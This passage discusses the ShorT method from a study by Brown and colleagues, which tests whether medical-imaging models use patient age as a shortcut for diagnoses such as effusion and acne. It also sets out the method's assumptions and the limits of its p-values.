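The effusion results follow the expected order and show that encoding age is not, by itself, evidence of a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age when the link between age and effusion was strong, and by 1.6% when the researchers had removed it.

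The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, and the models encoded age and were unfair. Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (0.177) and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But that correlation is close to the 0.224 they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two cases may be more alike than they concluded.

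ShorT retrains the model instead of editing images, so it needs no assumptions about edit quality. It does assume that $\lambda$ changes the encoding reliably and over a wide range, and that the unfairness measure is precise enough for small groups of patients. Its counterpart of the isolation assumption is that changing $\lambda$ affects unfairness only through the attribute. A strongly negative $\lambda$ might violate this by damaging features that the diagnosis needs, which could change the error rates. This is a possible concern for effusion, where weaker encoding of age came with lower performance, but the cardiomegaly models showed no such trade-off.

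The result describes a training method rather than one particular model. Brown and colleagues say that ShorT shows whether shortcut learning is statistically present, but not how strong it is. The sample behind the p-values is the set of trained models, so training more models can lower a p-value without adding any patients. A significant correlation may therefore still not hold in another hospital.
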